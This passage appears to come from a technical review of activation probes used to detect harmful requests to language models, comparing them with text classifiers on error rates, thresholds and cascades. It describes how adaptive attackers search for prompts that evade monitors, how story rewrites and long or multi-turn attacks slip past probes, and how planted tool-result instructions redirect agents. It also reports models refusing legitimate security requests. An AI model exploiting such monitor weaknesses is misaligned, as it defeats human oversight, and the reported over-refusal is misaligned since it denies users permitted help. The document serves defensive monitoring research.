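That advantage exists only if the probe reads the model's own judgement. Developers usually train harm probes on labels assigned by people or other models, and the optimiser will use anything in the activations that predicts those labels, including topic, vocabulary or phrasing.

The labels need not match the model's view either. The sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo", from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), is false, but a given model might classify it as true. A probe trained on outside labels can still track the model's belief, so the labels alone don't show what a probe detects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. It concluded that the probes may be tracking belief more than truth, partly because their scores predicted when a model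 would take back an answer.

When two properties nearly always occur together, a detector's high accuracy doesn't show which one it detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a lie-detection test in which the model is told to be honest in half the trials and to deceive in the other half. If the model lies at rate d₁ when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive, a detector that reads only the instruction has an accuracy of ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂] at detecting lies. This is 100 per cent for a model that always follows the instruction.

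A probe can score well as a detector of harm even if it only detects that the model is about to refuse. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a balanced test set and answers 98 per cent of the harmless ones, such a probe would have an accuracy of ½(0.95 + 0.98), or 96.5 per cent. It would still miss every case in which the model recognises harm but complies anyway.

Researchers have several controls for this, which rule out different things. Control tasks, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test whether a probe has memorised its training data. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent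 on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That inference is too strong for harm, because a probe that detected only the topic of weapons would also do far better on the real labels than on random ones.

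Matched pairs are a better test of whether a probe is responding to topic or style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with at least 98 per cent accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove phrasing typical of harmful prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent correctly. On the original data, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes, usually scoring above 95 per cent.

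These probes had learned to detect how people phrase requests in collections of harmful prompts. That doesn't show that the activations lack a harm signal, because nothing in the training data penalised relying on phrasing. Adding harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones might have produced a different probe. Wang and colleagues also mainly read the last token at the last layer, where the model is about to choose its next word.

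Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. A direction that encoded only topic or phrasing would not obviously produce the result Zhao and colleagues got in their reply inversion task. But that result applies only to the direction they added. A trained probe may also draw on other components of the activation, so its developer would have to steer along the probe's own weights to test whether the model uses that direction.

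The most direct control is to test the probe on requests where the model's judgement and the human label disagree. If a person has labelled a request harmful but the model judges it harmless, a probe that reads the model's judgement should not fire, while one that has learned the labels should. This control tests what a probe reads rather than how useful it is, since the second probe would have been the better filter for that request.

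Such cases are hard to find, since someone has to establish the model's judgement without using the probe. Zhao and colleagues inferred it from the cluster an activation fell into, which makes the argument partly circular. *Telling FIBS* avoids this circularity by asking the model in a neutral setting, but this assumes that the model answers candidly there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers studying strategic deception still lack examples they can label with confidence. It is easier to establish the model's judgement of harmful requests, because the model usually has no reason to hide it.

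### Errors in common

A probe that has learned vocabulary will tend to fail on the same attacks as a text classifier, and the value of running both depends on how often that happens. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks, the probe misses 10 per cent, and the system blocks a request if either one fires. An attack gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(probe misses, given that the classifier missed).

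If the errors are independent, the last term is 10 per cent, and both monitors miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of attacks. If the probe misses half of what the classifier misses, the result is 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 attacks, 250 then get through instead of 50, even though the correlation between the two monitors' errors is only about 0.31. The probe misses 10 per cent of all attacks in both cases, so testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference. At worst, the probe misses everything that the classifier misses, and 500 attacks get through, as many as with the classifier alone.

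Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard that fails in different cases from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. In the example above, a probe that missed 20 per cent of attacks independently of the classifier would let 1 per cent past both, compared with 2.5 per cent for the more accurate probe whose misses overlap with the classifier's.

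All of these percentages are averages over a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker tries new variants until one gets through. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of passing both monitors, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would pass is 63 per cent. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt or share it. Both monitors will miss that prompt almost every time, even if their errors were independent on the original attacks, because the attackerselected it for passing both.

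A search can also exploit weaknesses that the monitors share. Both scores come from the same text, so a framing that makes a request seem milder may lower both at once, and an attacker who learns that it works will use it again. But the prompt must still get a useful answer out of the model, so the attacker can't use a disguise that the model can't decode. The attacker also needs feedback, which a block provides, while silently passing the case to a reviewer reveals much less.

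## Detection tests on labelled prompts

Most evidence on how well probes detect harm comes from offline tests, in which researchers run a probe on a fixed set of labelled prompts and count its errors. The result depends heavily on the prompts they choose. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural-network probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three public datasets. They reported F1 scores of 99 per cent on one dataset and 83 and 84 per cent on the other two. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

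A near-perfect score may only mean that the test was easy. When Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, but a classifier that used only words and word pairs also reached 0.96 to 0.98. To judge a probe, researchers need to test it on prompts that differ from its training prompts and compare it with another detector.

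### Latent Guard

Latent Guard needs only about 100 refused harmful requests and 100 answered harmless ones. The developer averages each group's activations at every layer. If h is a new request's activation at one layer, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the harmful and harmless averages there, the score is

mean over all layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)].

The alarm fires when the score is zero or more, which means that the activations are, on average across layers, at least as similar to the harmful group as to the harmless one. Suppose a model had three layers, and the similarities to the harmful and harmless groups were 0.70 and 0.66 at the first, 0.58 and 0.60 at the second, and 0.81 and 0.75 at the third. The differences are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.06, which average about 0.03, so the alarm fires.

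Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on requests that had already jailbroken the monitored model through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They judged Latent Guard comparable or better across these methods. They emphasise the result for persuasion prompts on Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75 per cent correctly and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8 per cent.

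The model had complied with all of these requests, so Latent Guard would have stopped three quarters of the persuasion attacks that refusal training had let through and missed the rest.

The 75 per cent score doesn't measure false alarms, because all the persuasion prompts were harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100 per cent, so some of Latent Guard's lead may come from a more sensitive threshold.

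Mishra and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a test on 15 models. They used 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong label. The harmful requests contained slang, misspellings, legitimate-sounding reasons or jailbreak tactics, and the harmless ones contained violent words or the same jailbreak tactics. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5 per cent. At these thresholds, the models' own refusals caught 32 per cent of the harmful prompts, Latent Guard caught 23 per cent and Llama Guard 3 caught nearly 40 per cent.

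Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard on all 15 models. The classifier that looked only at words and word pairs also beat Latent Guard on all 15 when measured by AUROC. Training Latent Guard on 20 times as many examples raised its median AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65. Llama Guard 3 was also better at ranking persuasion prompts. The retest makes it unlikely that Latent Guard is generally better than Llama Guard 3, but it doesn't directly contradict the original figure, because Qwen2 was not among the 15 models.

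A linear probe trained at the same token did better than Latent Guard. With 2,000 examples per class, it caught about 32 per cent, the same as refusal and about the same as a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate small model. The probe clearly beat this classifier only on persuasion prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher, with a clear lead on every model. Activations may therefore help detect persuasion prompts, as the original study suggested, but only with far more labelled examples than Latent Guard uses.

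### Anthropic's study of reusing a model's computation

Cunningham and colleagues measured a probe's value by the size of the separate classifier needed to match it. They trained all their detectors on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude 3.5 models, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, some altered in ways absent from the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers, people who try to break a system to test it, had used to get harmful answers from a model.

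The probes used activations from a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family. Performance was measured with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent and gives extra weight to the low end, where a deployed detector has to operate.

| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
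|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier with a 0.6% overhead |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 0.1% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overheads |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the highest smoothed score |
| Copy of the model with its final layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly better than a classifier with a 25% overhead |

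The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The added question asks whether the input contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the activation at the end of the question. Adding the question takes more compute because the model has to process extra text.

The retrained layer receives activations from the unchanged layers below it and learns to classify prompts as harmful or not. Retraining more layers, up to 16, gave no clear further improvement. The partly retrained models fitted prompts like those in training less well than separate classifiers with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained models generalised better to unfamiliar attacks because they were built on a larger model. If so, most of the useful computation would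 come from the main model, which would support the case for using activations.

The study also tried using a low-compute detector to clear prompts that looked safe and pass the rest to a classifier as large as the main model. The average computation per harmless prompt is c₁ + f·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the computation each stage uses per prompt and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. If a probe uses 0.1 per cent of the main model's computation and passes on 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1 per cent. The best arrangements cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

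Some pairs did slightly better than the large classifier alone, apparently because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. An attacker might reverse this advantage by finding harmful prompts that the first stage reliably clears. The red-teamers in this study had attacked other Claude models and knew nothing about these detectors, so the results don't show how hard that would be.

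### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than harmful intent and includes innocent requests for medical advice. An alarm from these probes might help an operator choose which conversations to examine more closely, but it would be a poor reason to block a user.

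OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled six existing datasets for testing, which included medical notes, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and reached an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed comparably to language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

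At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They thought the probe would work better as a first filter with a looser threshold, since a false alarm would then only lead to another check.

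Real conversations would probably be harder to classify than the test conversations. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those it rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. The tests therefore contain few of the borderline cases that a monitor would have to classify.

Prompts written by hand exposed specific errors in the probe. A question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" triggered it, but the same question without the word "emergency" did not. The probe could miss calls for "responsible money laundering". Its score also fell when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary preceded a request for instructions on harassing people in the street.

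Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the dataset used for testing improved the probes considerably. With more of these conversations, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison favours the probes, because McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples. Still, the results suggest that an operator could improve a probe by labelling a small sample of its own traffic.

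### From token scores to one score

In the same study, probes that read only the last token did consistently worse than the best probes, which read every token. A probe that reads every token needs a rule for combining its scores into one. The choice of rule was decisive when Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens of input.

The simplest rule is the mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, where sⱼ is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. An attention probe learns a second number for each token, aⱼ, which determines how much that token counts. Its score is

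Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ).

A third rule takes the highest token score. A fourth takes the highest rolling mean, averaging the scores of, say, ten neighbouring tokens at a time.

Suppose ten harmful tokens in a row each score 6, every other token scores −1, and the alarm fires above 0. Suppose the attention probe has learned to give tokens scoring 6 about 55 times the weight of the others (a = 4 for those tokens and 0 for the rest). The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 6.

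| Rule | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 100,000 tokens, one stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.93 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 5.9 | 1.5 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest rolling mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

Averaging the scores of all tokens misses a harmful passage if it makes up a small enough part of the prompt. Attention weighting works on longer prompts but eventually fails too, because the small weights on 99,990 harmless tokens can add up to more than the large weights on ten harmful ones. Taking the maximum score never misses the passage, but a single odd token sets off a false alarm, and longer prompts tend to contain more odd tokens. A rolling mean raises an alarm only when several suspicious tokens are close together.

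The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest average. It does this with ten separately learned sets of weights.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests because defenders ask similar questions. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the user's prompt.

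The tests used several kinds of harmless prompt. Ordinary traffic consisted of coding requests. The short hard negatives were legitimate security questions, such as how attackers exploited a known software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Long harmless prompts combined a coding request with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers created the long attacks by inserting a harmful request into similar material.

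| Test set | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe scored by maximum | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short traffic | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.88% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41% | 10.07% | 17.45% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 3.28% | 70.49% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
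| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.35% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 35.91% | 2.70% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 0.8% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red-team prompts | 47.56% | 43.39% | 3.94% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The mean linear probe missed about one in seven short attacks but almost every long one. Testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed this. The attention probe had nearly the same problem. When scored by the maximum, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of long harmless prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 per cent of long harmless prompts.

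An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34 per cent of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations were too big to fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe comes close to that miss rate after training only on short examples.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched for better probe designs. After about 2,500 attempts, its best probe missed 4.76 per cent of long attacks and flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary traffic. Its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. Both AlphaEvolve designs in the comparison used some form of maximum over tokens, although AlphaEvolve had not been instructed to use one.

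The selected probe did worst on the "adaptive red-team" prompts, missing 42.46 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these prompts by rewriting each attack once as part of a story, so despite the name, it did not learn from failed attempts. An earlier version gave the attacking model feedback over several turns, but this worked no better than the same number of fresh attempts. A separate automatic grader checked that the attacked model's answer was still harmful, so a rewrite that made the request innocent could not count as a successful attack.

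Prompted Flash missed half as many of these rewritten attacks as the probe did, and half as many multi-turn attacks. The probe did better on known jailbreaks and raised about half as many false alarms on short hard negatives. This may be because its training included hard negatives labelled by security experts, while Flash had only written instructions. The researchers tried eight other prompts for the Gemini classifiers, but none reduced both misses and false alarms.

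Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Every figure for multi-turn hard negatives is close to a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably contained 61 conversations. The gap between the attention probe's 3.28 per cent and the selected probe's 11.48 per cent would then be five conversations. The researchers also found that results could vary substantially between training runs. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. These sources of error are far too small to explain the failures of the mean and attention probes on long prompts.

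### How the errors were weighted

Kramár and colleagues used a weighted average of the error rates to choose a threshold and compare detectors. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. An extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks in a set. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily because attacks are rare, and even a low false alarm rate would affect many ordinary users.

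An earlier draft gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds chosen using that weight, the selected design fired on 0.21 per cent of ordinary traffic and 2.01 per cent of short hard negatives, but it missed 16.71 per cent of short attacks and 69.61 per cent of the red-team prompts. The researchers changed the weight because they thought the miss rates were too high. The probe's headline figures therefore depend on a judgement about how serious missed attacks are relative to false alarms, as well as on the quality of the probe.

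With the final weights, prompted Flash had the lowest average error, at 2.04 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21 per cent. The selected probe scored 2.64 per cent and the mean linear probe 6.18 per cent. No probe in this comparison scored below 2.38 per cent, although the paper in places describes its best probes as better than the language models. The error bars are wide, so "comparable" is a fairer description, which is still a strong result for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

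### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Because the selected probe and Flash tend to make different errors, the researchers also combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends anything in between to Flash, whose classification is final. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would send a prompt scoring 0.6 to Flash and clear one scoring 0.1 without using Flash.

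Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that deferred about 8 per cent of cases had a lower error than either detector alone. They also report that a cascade can match or beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. These figures are not fully consistent. Sending 8 per cent of similar-length prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, and an appendix puts the deferred share at about 3 per cent. By any of these figures, the cascade avoids more than 90 per cent of the calls to Flash.

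The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers chose the operating point that did best on the test data, which tends to make it look better than it would on new prompts. They thought this risk was small because they varied only one quantity. Most of the points on their cost curve also had overlapping confidence intervals.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. Adding even a one-billion-parameter language model, which did worse than the probe when used alone, improved the result. Both studies therefore found that probes and text classifiers make partly different errors on fixed test sets.

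A cascade helps only with prompts whose probe scores fall between the two thresholds. If a rewritten attack scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to Flash, so Flash can't correct the miss, even though it is much better than the probe at detecting such attacks. The share of prompts deferred to Flash is therefore less informative than the share of the probe's misses that fall between the thresholds.

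### Whose labels the probes learned

All of these probes were trained on labels that came at least partly from outside the monitored model. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 models generated harmful and harmless prompts from written rules. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes conversations, and security experts labelled many of the prompts in the Gemini study. The Latent Guard study took its examples from datasets already sorted into harmful and harmless, and also checked whether the model refused them.

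McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. They found that its labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators, sometimes more than the annotators agreed with each other. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that Llama-3.3-70B makes the same distinction itself. An operator who only wants to catch prohibited requests may not care whether it does, and may even prefer a probe that follows the company's definition of harm rather than the model's.

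It matters for the claim that a tripwire uses the model's own recognition of harm, which high accuracy alone can't establish. Mishra and colleagues offer a partial test that compares models with each other. For two models, A and B, they take the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They compute π_AB, the AUROC with which A's detector ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered, and π_BA, the same figure for B. The statistic is

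Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both detectors give every prompt the same score, a ranking that fits A's refusals well must fit B's equally badly, and Π is 0. A positive Π means each detector's scores follow its own model's behaviour. Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. For comparison, the probability that a model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word gave 0.45.

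Moving Latent Guard to the later token also raised the share of harmful reworded prompts it caught from 23 to 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for refusal. But much of that gain came from replies that the researchers' search for stock refusal phrases had wrongly counted as answers, so the improved detector was largely detecting the model's decision to refuse. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

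The low Π at the end of the instruction shows that Latent Guard's score there is mostly independent of that decision. The score could reflect a judgement of harm that the models share, or only features of the wording that they all represent. A text classifier without access to activations gives every model the same score for a prompt, so its Π is exactly 0.

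## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It screens them with a probe that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The probe raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Reviewing every alarm, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours.

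A second monitor can screen the alarms before anyone reads them. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 200 false ones remain. Of these, 29 per cent are true, and reviewing them all takes about 23 hours, but nine more cases are missed.

In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h)),

where h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. When h is this small, f matters far more than d. A perfect detection rate would add only ten true alarms in the example, while a false positive rate ten times lower would remove 9,000 false ones.

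Many tests are too small to measure such low false positive rates. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detector that fired on none of 100 harmless prompts. But a detector with a false positive rate of nearly 3 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would produce nearly 300,000 false alarms.

### Why AUROC does not describe an alarm

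An operator runs an alarm at one threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. Suppose a probe scores every harmful case above 92 per cent of harmless cases but below the remaining 8 per cent. Its AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that allows false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless cases catches no harmful ones. Another probe might score half of the harmful cases above every harmless case, and the other half above only 70 per cent of them. Its AUROC is 0.85, but it can catch half of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

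Gao examined how much this matters for activation monitors, and also asked what should count as one false alarm. Researchers usually compute the false positive rate per reading, such as one prompt or one step of an agent's work. A single task can involve many readings, and an alarm on any of them may interrupt it. If each reading has a probability p of a false alarm and the n readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

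1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reading has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6 per cent over five readings, 40.1 per cent over ten and 64.2 per cent over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-reading task at 5 per cent, the operator could allow only about 0.5 per cent per reading. The total is lower if the readings rise and fall together. If the operator doesn't know how the readings depend on each other, the rate for ten readings could be anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent, so the operator has to measure it on whole tasks.

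The operator also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score in a sample of m independent harmless cases. The true false positive rate can exceed 5 per cent only if all m cases came from the lower-scoring 95 per cent of harmless cases. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 cases and 4.8 per cent for 59. The operator therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10 per cent rate and 2,995 for the 0.1 per cent rate in the opening example. It doesn't estimate how many harmful cases the threshold will catch, and it holds only if the harmless cases in use resemble the sample.

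Gao then tested monitors in four settings. In one of them, AgentDojo, a tool-using agent built on Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result containing a planted instruction. The monitor reads the agent's activations at its next step and predicts whether the agent will follow the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted errors per case. A probe on the average activation ranked the runs with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5 per cent setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. A probe on the last token's activation caught two of them.

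At the 10 per cent setting, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe run (18.7 per cent), and a monitor that combined the probe with text features did so in 20.0 per cent. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of a rate as high as the probe's would have been about 0.2 per cent, so the two sets evidently differed. The test was small, with 38 unsafe cases when Gao had set a minimum of 40. It also treated ten runs as one case, which is harsher than monitoring an agent that attempts each task once.

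Activations did help in two other settings. One used high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, and in the other the monitor had to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request.

| What the monitor predicts | Caught at the 5% setting, text only | Caught at 5%, text and activations | Caught at 10%, text only | Caught at 10%, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 37.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
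| Refusal | 61.3% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | 5.3% | 2.6% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The largest gain, 26 points on high-stakes conversations, came against a text monitor that used only word features. In the other two rows, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the 10 per cent setting, the gain on high-stakes conversations was no longer statistically clear. Gao had fixed a level of 80 per cent beforehand, and neither of the two successful combinations caught that share at both settings. In the fourth setting, which involved a browser agent, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because the 23 independent harmless calibration cases were too few to certify even a 10 per cent one.

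Gao also retrained the refusal probe to improve its ranking of cases only where the false positive rate is below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent setting it caught more refusals (81.1 per cent, up from 77.8) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7 per cent, down from 8.7). Gao did this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at 5 per cent caught fewer refusals than before retraining. The retraining method is unproven, but the example shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be a worse alarm than one with a lower AUROC.

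### Where false alarms come from

A probe that detects the subject of a request will also flag legitimate requests about that subject. *The Entanglement Wall* measures this with 450 pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz derived harm directions for five models from ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of the harmful ones. On new requests of this ordinary kind, every AUROC was at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs, the same thresholds flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

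Those probes had flagged at most three of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a common test for oversensitivity. The prompts use alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process. But Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. One probe's result on XSTest therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and passing the test doesn't show that a probe can handle an alarming topic.

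Within each pair in *The Entanglement Wall*, the harmful request usually scored higher than the legitimate one. But the same threshold has to be used for every topic, and a legitimate question about malware may score higher than a harmful question about something milder. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some pairs and applied them to the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23 to 33 per cent. Classifiers trained on matched pairs reduced this average to between 4 and 11 per cent on the three models tested, so the activations do contain much of the information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 12 per cent after the same training, which suggests the choice of training examples mattered more than access to the activations.

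Defensive security is a hard case because defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, including 43.8 per cent of those about hardening a system and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation (21.8 per cent against 11.6), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

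These figures measure refusals, so they don't directly measure any probe's false positive rate. But a probe that mostly detects refusal would repeat the models' mistakes, and one that detects topic would do poorly on the same requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini fired about ten times as often on legitimate security questions as on ordinary traffic.

Fiction can cause false alarms because many jailbreaks present a harmful request as part of a story. If the training data contains stories only on the harmful side, the classifier can learn to treat storytelling as a warning sign. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes the kind of harmless example that would correct this. A request for advice on protecting one's own work from piracy is written as a film script about a character doing the same, with a note that the script is purely fictional.

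In medicine, the text of a request may not show whether it is harmful. A nurse who asks at what dose a drug becomes dangerous needs the same facts as a poisoner. *The Entanglement Wall* treats the correct label as a function of the text, the user's intent and the context, including whether the user is authorised. A probe on the request can detect intent and context only as far as the text reveals them, so better training can't remove all of its errors.

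Some false alarms occur on prompts that have nothing to do with a dangerous subject. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, leaving one dataset out of training each time and testing on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 6.8 per cent of harmless prompts overall. It flagged 0.4 per cent of the general requests in the Dolly dataset but 17 per cent of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron. When the training data included other Enron emails, the rate was below 1 per cent. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89 per cent accuracy using the activations, so a probe can easily learn what harmless datasets look like instead of what makes a prompt harmless.

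The choice of threshold had the same problem. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. When Fomin set the probe to match Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3 per cent, the probe caught 56 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 29 per cent for Llama Guard. At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the probe caught only 20 per cent, less than half as many as Prompt Guard 2, another text classifier from Meta. That false positive rate is still four times the one in the opening example.

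An alarm triggered by the model's recognition of harm also goes off for blunt requests that the model refuses. If users send 5,000 such requests and the probe flags 90 per cent of them, the queue gains 4,500 alarms, fifty times the 90 that reviewers are looking for.

### Combining scores and adding a second stage

Requiring both recognition and compliance would remove those 4,500 alarms. It would remove few of the 10,000 false ones, because a model usually answers harmless requests. For example, a legitimate question about malware would still trigger the alarm if it scored high and the model answered it.

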